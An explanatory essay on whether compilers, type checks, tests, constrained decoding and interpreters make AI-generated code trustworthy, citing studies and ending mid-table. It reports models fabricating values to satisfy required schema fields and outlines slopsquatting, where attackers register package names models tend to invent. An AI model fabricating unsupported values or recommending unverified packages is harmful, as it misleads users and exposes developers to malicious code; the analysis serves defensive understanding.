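# Does formal syntax make machine-generated code more trustworthy or only more plausible?

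## The claim that code is easier to trust than prose

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The same model can produce an essay, a legal brief or a computer program. Unlike the other two, a program has a formal syntax, a set of rules exact enough that another program can check whether a text follows them. English has no rules this exact. A false sentence can also be grammatical, and a computer will print it without reporting an error.

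Long before language models, software developers built automatic checks that rely on code's formal syntax. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and stops if the code breaks the rules of the language. A functional test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker verifies a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Many developers therefore infer that a model's code is safer to rely on than its prose, since these tools can reject code without a human reading it. Whether they are right depends on how much wrong code passes the checks.

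### Willison's argument and Krycho's reply

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (March 2025), Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, argues that a model does the least harm when it invents a function or a software library. He was responding to developers who kept complaining that such inventions had destroyed their confidence in the tool. A program that calls a nonexistent function stops with an error as soon as anyone runs it. The developer then corrects the line or pastes the error message back to the model so it can try again. A false statement in prose produces no error, so a reader has to doubt it, then find and check a source. With code, Willison writes, "you get a powerful form of fact checking for free". Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* draws the same contrast, calling invented material "easier to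 spot" in code than in natural language.

The record on prose gives the argument some support. Willison keeps a log of AI fabrications, and several of them got past people whose job was to catch them. A July 2025 entry describes a trial judge's order that relied on nonexistent court cases. That October, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of the $440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a report with faulty citations. In May 2026, the New York Times corrected an article in which a reporter had presented an AI summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quotation. The log doesn't show how often such failures occur, but in none of these cases did software check the false text before it reached readers.

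Thomas Ptacek took the claim further in June 2025 in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, an essay on the blog of the hosting company Fly.io. The essay discusses coding agents, which use a model to read files, write code, run it and revise it with little human help. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, the agent detects the error and returns it to the model, which tries again, usually without the developer noticing. Ptacek therefore calls hallucination "(more or less) a solved problem". In its strongest form, then, the claim is that errors a machine can detect never reach the user and require no human attention to fix.

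Both writers use "hallucination" to mean only a reference to something that does not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) uses a wider definition, and its results are less reassuring. The researchers gave 270 impossible requests to 17 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Some requests named a package, a piece of reusable code, that nobody had published. Others asked for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible. The models wrote ungrounded code in 54% of their responses. The researchers then sorted the hallucinations by the earliest tool that would catch each one. They found that 47% would fail on installing, importing or calling something nonexistent, as Willison predicts. Another 43% would compile and run, and could be detected only by a false claim in a comment, a function name or the accompanying explanation. One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss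 120B, invented a sentence from Intel's processor manual and built a data structure that relied on the guarantee in that sentence.

Those percentages come from trick requests, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary work goes wrong. They do show where Willison's argument stops applying, because comments and explanations are prose, even inside a program, and a compiler skips them.

In the post, Willison warns mainly about mistakes that the compiler does not catch, which "happen all the time". Code from a model usually looks excellent, with sensible variable names, convincing comments and a logical structure, and Willison thinks this can lull a reader into trusting it, just as a fluent chatbot answer can. Willison recommends running the code and watching it work. By December 2025, in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison was asking developers to attach evidence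 that their code works whenever they submit a change.

The programmer Chris Krycho replied within about a week, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. Krycho accepts Willison's premises but draws the opposite conclusion. Whether a function exists is "statically knowable", meaning that one can find out without running the program. Krycho argues that a model that gets this wrong will get subtler things wrong too, so the developers who lost confidence were right to do so. Willison treats an invented function as a fault that someone removes, but Krycho sees it as a symptom of a problem that remains after the fix.

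*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) provides evidence for Krycho's inference. It studies 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models as solutions to programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. For part of the collection, the models received the error message and up to two more attempts. The most trivial fault on the list was a missing import, where the program uses a library without naming it at the top of the file. After feedback, 19.6% of the programs with this fault still had it, 68.0% no longer had it but failed their tests, and 12.4% passed. So only about 15% of the programs in which the model repaired the visible error worked.

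Hard problems may explain part of this, since a model given a problem too hard for it will make both obvious and subtle mistakes. Most of the seven models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Krycho's word for the inference, "certainly", is too strong. Dasu and colleagues found that gpt-oss 120B accepted every request for a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package, but only 26% of the theoretical impossibilities. A model can therefore be prone to inventing names without being equally prone to bad reasoning. Visible errors are evidence of hidden ones, but how strong that evidence is varies by model.

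### Six checks on one function

"Run the code, see if it works" covers several checks that catch different errors. *Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (2025) describes errors in generated code as a hierarchy, from syntax errors, which any compiler finds, to functional errors, which are the hardest to detect. The five-line Python function below illustrates this hierarchy. It should return the median of a list of prices (the middle value once they are in order), or zero if the list is empty.

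```python
def middle_price(prices: list[float]) -> float:
    from statistics import median
    if not prices:
        return 0.0
    return median(prices)
```

The parser first checks whether the text is well-formed Python, and it rejects the whole thing if the colon at the end of line one is missing. But it still accepts the text if line four is changed to `return "none"`, although the function then returns a word where line one specifies a number.

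A type checker catches that error without running the code, by comparing each operation with the kinds of data it accepts. Java and Rust check types during compilation, while Python developers can use a separate tool. Now suppose line two imports `median` from `pricekit`, a package that nobody has ever published. Python developers often set their type checkers to ignore missing packages, and with that setting the line passes.

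Trying to install `pricekit` would reveal that it was invented, because the registry, the public store that supplies packages by name, would have no package with that name. But the lookup checks only whether the name exists. Anyone can register a name that models tend to invent, and some invented names already belong to something else. One of the models that Dasu and colleagues tested recommended a package called `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. The Python registry does have a `pywfm`, but it dates from 2015 and is for an unrelated machine-learning method. A successful lookup also doesn't show how the code behaves. Without lines three and four, the function would crash on an empty list, but the registry would still find every package.

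Running the function reveals the crash only if someone tries an empty list, so this check is only as good as the inputs chosen. It also misses every error that produces a wrong answer without a crash. If `mean` replaces `median` in lines two and five, the function computes the average. No list containing prices will make it crash, but for prices of 1, 2 and 9 it returns 4 instead of 2.

How many errors go unnoticed depends partly on the language. When a calculation produces a number too large for its allotted space, a Rust program in debugging mode stops, while a program in C, C++ or Java typically continues with a wrong value. Nogueira and colleagues attribute 44% of the Rust programs' runtime errors to such overflows, against 4% to 5% in each of the other three languages, where the same fault mostly goes undetected. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security firm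 Trail of Bits describes a related failure. Anthropic's model Claude had submitted an elaborate fix for a crash in a plagiarism detector that the engineer maintains. The fix stopped the crash but left the detector's output empty.

Functional tests check a program's output. A test that feeds in 1, 2 and 9 and expects 2 exposes the `mean` version, but one that uses 1, 2 and 3 does not, because the average and the median of those numbers are both 2. A test suite containing only that list and the empty list would pass the wrong function. Tests can also miss errors in real statistical programs. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) examined programs that language models had written from scratch and that ran successfully. Between 15% and 47% of them used the wrong statistical model, and unit tests, which are functional tests of small pieces of code, flagged none of these.

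A proof covers all inputs, including those nobody thought to try, but it cannot establish whether the specification describes the right function. Suppose the specification requires zero for an empty list and otherwise a result between the lowest and highest price. The `mean` version satisfies that for every list. It is still the wrong function, even though it parses, type-checks, finds its package, never crashes, passes its two tests and can be proved to meet the specification.

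A stricter specification would rule out the unwanted behaviour, but only if its writer knows what to specify. Trail of Bits gives an example of how little the code itself records. Three leading models translated a C function that adds one to an integer into the obvious Python. The two versions differ when the input is the largest value the C integer can hold, because Python returns the next integer while the C standard doesn't define the result. The C code doesn't show which behaviour its programmer was relying on.

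The late checks are important, even though they come last. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that functional bugs, in which the program does the wrong thing, are the most common type across the studies it covers, and that syntax checking and analysis of the code's text cannot fully deal with them.

### What a pass is worth

All six checks leave something out, so the useful quantity is how far a pass ought to move anyone's confidence. Probability theory has a standard answer. Write the odds that a program is correct as the chance that it is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. Then, by Bayes' theorem:

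```
odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)
```

P(pass | correct) is the share of correct programs that pass the check, and P(pass | wrong) is the share of wrong programs that pass it. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a program is correct by the ratio of the first share to the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, and that all the correct programs and 40% of the wrong ones compile. Then 700 programs compile, 500 of them correct, so seeing a program compile raises a developer's confidence in it from 50% to 71%. If the model gets better at writing code that compiles, so that 99% of its wrong programs do, then 995 programs compile and confidence rises only to 50.3%. A successful compile is now almost worthless as evidence of correctness, even though the compiler has not changed. A failed compile still proves that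 a program is wrong, because all correct programs compile, and this part of Willison's argument holds however much the models improve.

The ratios of successive checks multiply only if each one describes the programs that survived the check before. Whatever passes a type checker has already parsed, so parsing contributes nothing further. Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, built this arithmetic into a system that writes code and tests together. They treat each test result as a reading from a "noisy sensor" and work with logarithms, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying. Since a model wrote most of the tests, a test may itself be wrong. With *b* as the probability that it is sound, a pass adds

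```
ln [ (b + α(1 − b)) / (βb + γ(1 − b)) ]
```

to the log-odds that the code is correct, before a damping factor that slows the updates. Here α is the chance that correct code passes a faulty test, β the chance that wrong code passes a sound one, and γ the chance that wrong code passes a faulty one. If the test is certainly sound, *b* is 1 and the expression shrinks to ln(1/β), which is the simple formula again for a check that every correct program passes. Adding up many tests in this way presumes that they do not all share a blind spot. Ten lists of evenly spaced prices are hardly better than one, because the `mean` function passes them all.

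The formula also shows how Ptacek's agents make a successful compile less informative. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 programs fail to compile. If the developer discards those, 71% of the rest are correct. If an agent instead repairs all 300 so that they compile, perhaps 15% of them will be correct, roughly the share that Nogueira and colleagues found for missing imports. The user then receives 45 more correct programs, for a total of 545 out of 1,000. But each program now has only a 54.5% chance of being correct, and the user can no longer use the compiler to filter out incorrect programs because they all compile.

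Code is plausible when a reader or an automatic check finds nothing wrong with it. It is trustworthy when it is likely enough to be correct for its intended use. Passing a check makes code more trustworthy if correct code passes that check much more often than incorrect code does. If both pass at about the same rate, a pass barely changes the chance that the code is correct, and a reader who feels more confident because of it has false assurance.

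The ratio can fall because developers train models on the checks meant to evaluate their output. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write tests, giving it one point for output with correct syntax and taking one away otherwise. It added further rewards and penalties based on what happened when the tests ran. The syntax reward teaches a model to write text that parses, whether or not the logic improves. Rewards for passing tests do encourage correct code, as far as the tests can measure correctness.

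Models have become better at writing code that compiles. On the same C++ problems, Nogueira and colleagues counted 2,486 compilation errors from Qwen2.5 14B, an older and smaller model, and 102 from gpt-oss 120B. The drop could mean that wrong programs now compile more often, in which case a successful compile is weaker evidence that a program is correct. It could also mean that the model writes fewer wrong programs, which would give developers a reason to trust its code even before compiling it.

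Willison (2026), in *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, gives this other reason. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was the first model Willison trusted, and he trusted it for types of task he had already seen it handle. He compares this to relying on another team in a large company without reading that team's code. In the formula, this experience changes the odds before the check. If 90% of a model's programs are correct and 99% of the wrong ones compile, a successful compile raises confidence from 90% to 90.1%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the model's record.

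A good track record would also justify relying on a model's prose, so it does not show that formal syntax makes code more trustworthy. Code may still make the record easier to collect, because people can often see when a program fails in use. Even with a model he trusts, Willison has his agents start the web server and send it real requests, since a test suite can pass when the server will not boot.

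## The same question answered in prose, in a fixed format and in code

Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of her week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. How much does she earn in a 45-hour week? The question comes from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. A language model can write out the steps in sentences and conclude that she earns $460. It can fill in a fixed format, such as `{"answer": 460}`. It can also write a line of Python, `40 * 10 + 5 * 10 * 1.2`, and have a Python interpreter do the calculation.

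Suppose the model misreads the question and pays the overtime rate for all 45 hours. It gets $540 in all three forms, even though the sentences are grammatical, the format is valid and the Python runs. Now suppose it understands the question but multiplies badly. The prose and the fixed format both end with a wrong total, but the program gives the right one because Python does the multiplication. The fixed format and Python both have a formal syntax, but only Python can run, so comparing the three forms on the same questions helps separate the effect of syntax from the effect of running a program.

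### Removing invalid text as the model writes

A compiler examines a finished program. Constrained decoding applies the rules earlier, while the model is still writing, so that invalid text never appears.

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinarily, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and asks the model for the next set. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, describe the constrained version as follows:

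1. The model assigns its probabilities, and the software picks a token.
2. The software tests whether the text so far, with this token added, could still grow into a valid document.
3. If it could not, the software sets that token's probability to zero, scales up the others so that they again sum to one, and picks again.
4. If it could, the software adds the token and returns to the model. It accepts the marker that ends the text only when the document is complete.

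An ordinary compiler cannot do the test in the second step, because it judges whole programs and would reject any half-written line. In symbols, the model's probabilities change like this:

```
new P(token) = P(token) / Z    if the grammar permits the token
new P(token) = 0               otherwise
```

Z is the total probability the model assigned to the permitted tokens. When Z is close to 1, the model would probably have followed the grammar anyway, so the constraint changes little. When Z is close to 0, the grammar has excluded nearly everything the model was likely to write.

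Developers use constrained decoding most often for JSON, a format that stores data as named fields with values. A JSON schema lists the fields that a document must have and the kind of value each one takes. OpenAI sells the technique as Structured Outputs and promises that responses will always follow the developer's schema, with no required field missing and no value from outside a permitted list. That is a promise about form. To see what it leaves open, take an invoice that reads "Invoice 118. Two desk lamps, $80. Payment within 30 days", and this schema:

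```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "number": {"type": "integer"},
    "date": {"type": "string",
             "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    "total": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["number", "date", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The invoice has no date. The model copies the number and reaches `"date": "`. Say that it now gives a probability of 55% to `not`, the start of "not stated", 30% to a closing quotation mark, which would leave the date empty, 12% to the digit 2 and 3% to the digit 1. The pattern permits only digits here, so Z is 0.15. After rescaling, the 2 has a probability of 80% and the 1 has 20%. A few steps later the record is finished:

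```json
{"number": 118, "date": "2026-03-14", "total": 80}
```

This record is valid, but the date is false. Before the grammar was applied, the model gave an 85% probability to leaving the date out. Nothing in the record shows that, and the date looks as well founded as the invoice number.

The developer could have let the field hold `null`, which means "no value" in JSON. Under OpenAI's rules, the developer could not have made the field optional. When the company launched the feature in 2024, Willison noted that developers had to list every field as required.

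### Valid records with false values

*PhantomFill* (2026) measures how often models do this. In one test, models received a customer-service ticket that recorded a high priority and three earlier contacts but contained no transcript. The schema asked for the customer's sentiment, chosen from a fixed list, and a representative quote in free text. In all 20 trials, one model reported the sentiment as "frustrated", without evidence. The same model never invented a quote. It wrote "no quote available" in the free-text field, but the fixed list did not allow an answer like that. When the researchers supplied the transcript, all four models in this comparison filled in every field correctly every time.

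According to a summary in *Padding to k* (2026), required fields raised the fabrication rate to 100% in ten of the study's thirteen models. The open-weight models did not use an "insufficient evidence" option when it was added to the list, even when the decoder enforced the schema. Telling models not to make things up worked for only two of those tested.

Some models did better by ignoring the required format. Given the ticket, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet each refused in plain prose in all 20 trials, and Claude Opus returned JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". A decoder that enforced the schema would have prevented all of these answers, so strict enforcement can replace a visible failure with an invisible one. A model that refuses in one setting may also not refuse in another. Sonnet invented a crowd's sentiment in 90% of trials with a social media thread.

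Minimum list lengths can cause errors, as required fields can. *Padding to k* found that open-weight models pad their lists to reach the minimum number of entries a schema sets. Such padding may be hard to spot, because wrong extractions are rarely made up entirely. The paper cites an audit of GPT-4 on four extraction tasks in which text absent from the source made up at most 4.3% of the errors. A reviewer who only checks that each entry occurs somewhere in the document would miss most of the rest.

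*SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models in its prompt what to enter in a field they cannot fill: hash marks if it is a text field, and the first option if it takes a value from a fixed list. The hash marks are easy to recognise as filler, but the first option looks like any other answer, so the instructions themselves produce valid records with false content.

Even when the source contains the answer, a valid record is often wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, returned valid JSON in 99.3% of cases, but only 46.9% of its records were entirely correct. The best score for individual values was 83.0% on encyclopedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. All the models received the scans and recordings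 as text, so poor image or audio processing by the models cannot explain the drop.

Under the strict scoring, "United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American", and so did correct values in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9% rather than 79.8% on individual values. Reference answers can also be wrong. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports "major errors" in every dataset of this kind that it examined. Still, corrections of this size would not close a gap between 99% and 47%.

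For very small models, enforcing the format can also make the answers worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, ran three models with fewer than two billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on the same puzzles twice, first only asking for JSON and then enforcing a schema. Enforcement raised valid output from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, counting those that a reader could recover from broken JSON. A program that can use only valid JSON would have received about as many correct answers with enforcement as without it (11.0% compared with 12.0%), but far more wrong ones. The share of valid records that were correct fell from 20% to 11%.

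In Ray's calendar test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, both with a prompt alone and with the schema enforced. Every entry was valid under both methods, so broken JSON did not affect the comparison. With the prompt alone, 91.5% of entries were correct, compared with 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Nearly all the failures with the schema enforced had only the duration wrong. One request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

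This does not happen to every small model, and one of Ray's three gave more correct answers under enforcement. The effect also depends on how well the model already followed the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. Two models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their share of correct calls. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5, so most of the newly valid calls were still wrong.

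*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of errors that remain under constrained decoding, such as a permitted value that the user never asked for. No grammar can exclude these errors, because the right and wrong values are both legal. Once a decoder enforces a schema, every output passes, whether or not it is correct, so by the odds formula, passing doesn't change the odds that an output is correct.

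### Enforcing types as well as syntax

A grammar for JSON is simple, and a richer set of rules might exclude more errors. Mündler and colleagues tried this with TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which the compiler checks types. They found that syntax errors caused only 6% of the compile errors in the code their models wrote, and type errors caused the other 94%. They therefore built a decoder that tracks every variable and its type, and allows a token only if the program can still be completed without type errors.

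One example is a function that tests whether a piece of text represents a whole number. The program has already turned the text into a number called `num`, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. But `parseInt` takes text, so passing it `num` unchanged will not compile. Without type constraints, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)` and produced an error. The type-constrained decoder blocked that continuation and searched for ways to get from a number to text. It found `.toString()`, but it also allowed `.isFinite().toString()`, which yields the word "true" or "false" and would have made the function useless. The model's probabilities favored `.toString()`, and the model then completed the function correctly.

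Such a decoder prevents calls to nonexistent functions, which Willison considers the least dangerous mistakes. A list of registered package names could restrict imports in a similar way.

The experiment covered six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, including three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The models wrote TypeScript solutions to two standard sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, translated Python functions into TypeScript, and repaired programs that had failed to compile. If a program compiled without help, the researchers kept it. Otherwise they had the model write it again under the type constraint. They then ran the tests supplied with each problem.

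When models wrote or translated programs, compile errors fell by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% for writing and 5.0% for translation. These increases are relative, so on HumanEval the average pass rate for writing went from 57.5% to just 59.3%.

The published figures show where the rescued programs went. On HumanEval the six models wrote 3,816 programs in all, counting each of four attempts at 159 problems:

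| Outcome | Unconstrained | Type-constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 292 | 94 |
| Compiles but fails the tests | about 1,332 | about 1,458 |
| Passes the tests | about 2,192 | about 2,264 |

The constraint made 198 more programs compile. About 72 of these worked, and the other 126 compiled but were wrong. Only 292 programs had failed to compile without the constraint, so fixing all of them would have raised the pass rate by less than eight percentage points. Most of the wrong programs already compiled. On MBPP, a similar proportion of the newly compiling programs worked, about 42 out of 131.

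As with Ptacek's agents, the developer gets more working programs, but a successful compile is slightly weaker evidence that a program works. Among the HumanEval programs that compile, the share that work falls from 62% to 61%.

The share of rescued programs that work varies widely by model. For Qwen2.5 32B, 15 out of 21 worked. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the pass rates imply about 15 out of 99. Krycho's inference from visible errors to hidden ones therefore held far better for the weaker model. The largest relative gain, 37%, was in the repair task, where every program started out broken. Even there, CodeLlama 34B's success rate on HumanEval rose only from 17.5% to 27.4%.

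All six models are old by now, and stronger ones have less to gain. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints significantly helped Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B write documents with a formal syntax but made no difference to Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, a more recent coding model. It also found that a decoder whose rules omit part of the language blocks some valid text, which cut the share of correct outputs by up to 97%. Mündler and colleagues' decoder covers only part of TypeScript, but they kept every program that already compiled, which avoided some of this harm.

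### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

So far the format has mostly failed to make answers more reliable, and some researchers think it makes them less reliable, even for models much larger than Ray's. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models reasoning problems and classification tasks, with instructions that ranged from free prose to enforced JSON. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning and often raised them on classification, where a short list of permitted answers leaves less room for error. On GSM8K, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 75% in prose and 49% when it had to follow a JSON schema.

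One possible cause was the order of the fields. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode response. Models do better on such problems when they write out intermediate steps first, because each new token can build on those steps. Here the model had to answer before it had written any steps.

Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. Kurt mainly objected that the prompts were not equivalent. One of the JSON trials used a prompt with the instruction to "use the tool" but no tool name and no mention of JSON. After rewriting the prompts, Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B and got slightly better results with structure than without: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on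 a task about tracking shuffled objects.

The company has a commercial interest in that outcome, but the criticism of the prompts does not depend on it. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) agreed that the original study had major flaws but still concluded that structure can do harm.

Later studies separated asking for a format in the prompt from enforcing it in the decoder, which Tam and colleagues had changed together. The later studies disagree about which one lowers accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. In the open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

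Verma got the opposite result on GSM8K. Asking for JSON did little harm and sometimes helped, but enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.3.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement cannot be to blame under certain conditions. Suppose that the prompt is the same, that the model has already finished its reasoning, and that the grammar permits the correct answer. The probability of writing that answer, token by token, then becomes

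```
new P(correct) = P(correct) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)  ≥  P(correct)
```

where each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step along the correct answer. No Z exceeds 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability. Intuitively, the decoder removes some wrong answers and shares out their probability among the answers that remain.

The undated invoice shows why the last condition matters. The correct answer is that no date exists, but the schema does not permit that answer, so its probability drops to zero. The condition on reasoning matters too, because if the grammar also governs the reasoning, blocking one token can change the reasoning that follows. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the result may be better or worse. The proof therefore does not rule out a loss as large as Llama's in Verma's test.

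In their experiments, which held the prompt and the output format constant, enforcement matched or beat free writing. Most of the gain came from rules that contained knowledge about the answer. For the last-letters task with four names, they required exactly four letters, which excludes every answer of the wrong length. Such rules make a correct answer more likely, but only as far as someone can describe that answer in advance. On this task, four of six models still did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely and formatted the answer afterwards.

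Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, explains part of the disagreement by comparing stronger and weaker models on the same problems. Fan wrote an elaborate JSON prompt that asked for known values, an approach and verified steps, and a prose prompt that asked for the same content. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with both prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 80.7% with the prose prompt to 52.5% with the JSON one. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens before it reached the answer. But GPT-4o mini scored 28 points lower in JSON than in ordinary step-by-step prose, and the loss persisted when Fan quadrupled its token limit.

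Lee and colleagues had found no such penalty for Haiku on competition mathematics. Fan's problems were harder and the required JSON was longer, so both results can be right. Even a leading model can lose a little accuracy when the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a mathematics competition for talented school students, though the difference was only seven answers out of 133.

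The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to separate reasoning from formatting. When Fan let the models reason in prose and put the result into JSON afterwards, Haiku and GPT-4o mini recovered 80% to 87% of what they had lost. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss by separating the two steps. *CRANE* (2025) shows theoretically that a grammar permitting only final answers reduces what a model can compute, and that adding a free section for reasoning restores it. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines both steps in a single response, with the decoder enforcing the format only after the reasoning is complete.

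A strict format harms reasoning when it takes away the space a model needs to work through a problem, and weaker models on hard problems suffer most. Tasks that need little reasoning can even benefit from a strict format. *Lot Machine* (2026), which extracted data from auction catalogues, found that enforcing the schema slightly improved results for most models.

### What running the program adds

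The best evidence for code comes from arithmetic. Early language models often broke a word problem into sensible steps but then got the sums wrong. In *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models, the model wrote its reasoning as a Python program, and a Python interpreter ran the program to compute the answer. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), this method was more accurate than much larger models on 13 mathematical, symbolic and algorithmic tasks.

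JSON has a formal syntax but is not executed, so the experiments with it help separate the effect of syntax from that of the interpreter. If formal syntax alone improved arithmetic, models should do better on GSM8K in JSON than in prose. In Fan's test, the four models scored between 90% and 97% in prose and between 91% and 96% in JSON, with no significant difference for any of them. PAL's advantage in calculation therefore most likely came from the interpreter, and syntax was necessary only because an interpreter cannot run English prose.

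Chain of Code, a later method described in the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes the same distinction within a single program. An interpreter runs the code it can, and a language model predicts what the rest would have produced. For example, a program might count sarcastic reviews by calling a function `is_sarcastic` that nobody has written. The interpreter can do the counting, but the model has to judge each review. Although both parts look like code, the model's judgements are no more reliable than if it had written them in prose.

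Fan's scores also show how much less models now need an interpreter for simple problems. Sonnet 4.6 answered 97% of the GSM8K questions correctly in prose, so no method could add more than three percentage points. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. In the 81 wrong answers Fan analysed, weaker models tended to leave out reasoning steps, while stronger models' errors were more often in the arithmetic. An interpreter would prevent most of those arithmetic errors, even with large numbers.

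The interpreter does the calculation, so the model's only task is to turn the problem into a program. The interpreter runs whatever program it gets and cannot supply a missing step or correct a misreading of the problem.

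## Package names that models invent and others register

A program that calls an invented function crashes, which is why Willison ranks such inventions among a model's least harmful mistakes. The command to install an invented package also fails at first, but once somebody registers the name, the same command succeeds and downloads whatever that person uploaded.

Security researchers use the term "slopsquatting" for registering a package under a name that models tend to invent, so that people who follow the model's suggestion install it. Once someone does this, the invented name becomes dangerous, and the error message that Willison relies on no longer appears.

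### From a false name to running code

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The task was to set up monitoring for a program, and the model's code loaded two packages from npm, the JavaScript registry:

```js
require('@opentelemetry/auto')
require('@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node')
```

Only the second package is real. Both lines are correct JavaScript because the grammar only requires some text between the quotation marks. Install commands are just as permissive. For example, Python's `pip install` accepts any well-formed name and requests it from the registry.

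Outsiders cannot exploit this mistake because the part before the slash is a namespace, and npm lets only the namespace's owner publish there. Most package names lack this protection, and PyPI, the Python registry, has no such namespaces.

If a name is unregistered, the attack takes little skill. The attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions, notes which of the recommended packages do not exist, and uploads malicious code under one of those names. Opening an account requires only an email address, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Later, a developer asks a similar question, gets the same name and runs the install command. Installing a package can run code from it, so the attack can succeed even if the developer never runs their own program. A coding agent may also install the package without anyone reading the name first. Churilov's search for invented names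 across five models cost about $1,160 at list prices.

How quickly a false name does harm depends on the language. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, explain that naming a crate (Rust's word for a package) in source code does not download it. If the crate is missing, the build fails. Rust's build tool downloads the crate only after someone adds its name to `Cargo.toml`, the file that lists a project's dependencies. The tool may then run code from the crate while it is still compiling the program.

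In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea by publishing a harmless package on PyPI as `huggingface-cli`. That was the name of a real command, but the package that supplied it was called `huggingface_hub`. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports that people downloaded Lanyado's package and other code came to depend on it. In January 2026 the security company Aikido described a similar case on npm, `react-codeshift`, whose name combines the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

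### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half the tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from any install commands in the samples, then asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from their January 2024 lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

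The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of those cases the package did not exist. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, while the 13 open models averaged 21.7%. Rates ranged from 3.6% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.7% for CodeLlama 7B in JavaScript.

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in the first three:

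| Model | Invented share of package mentions, earlier versions | Invented share of package mentions, version 4 | Share of answers with an invented name, version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
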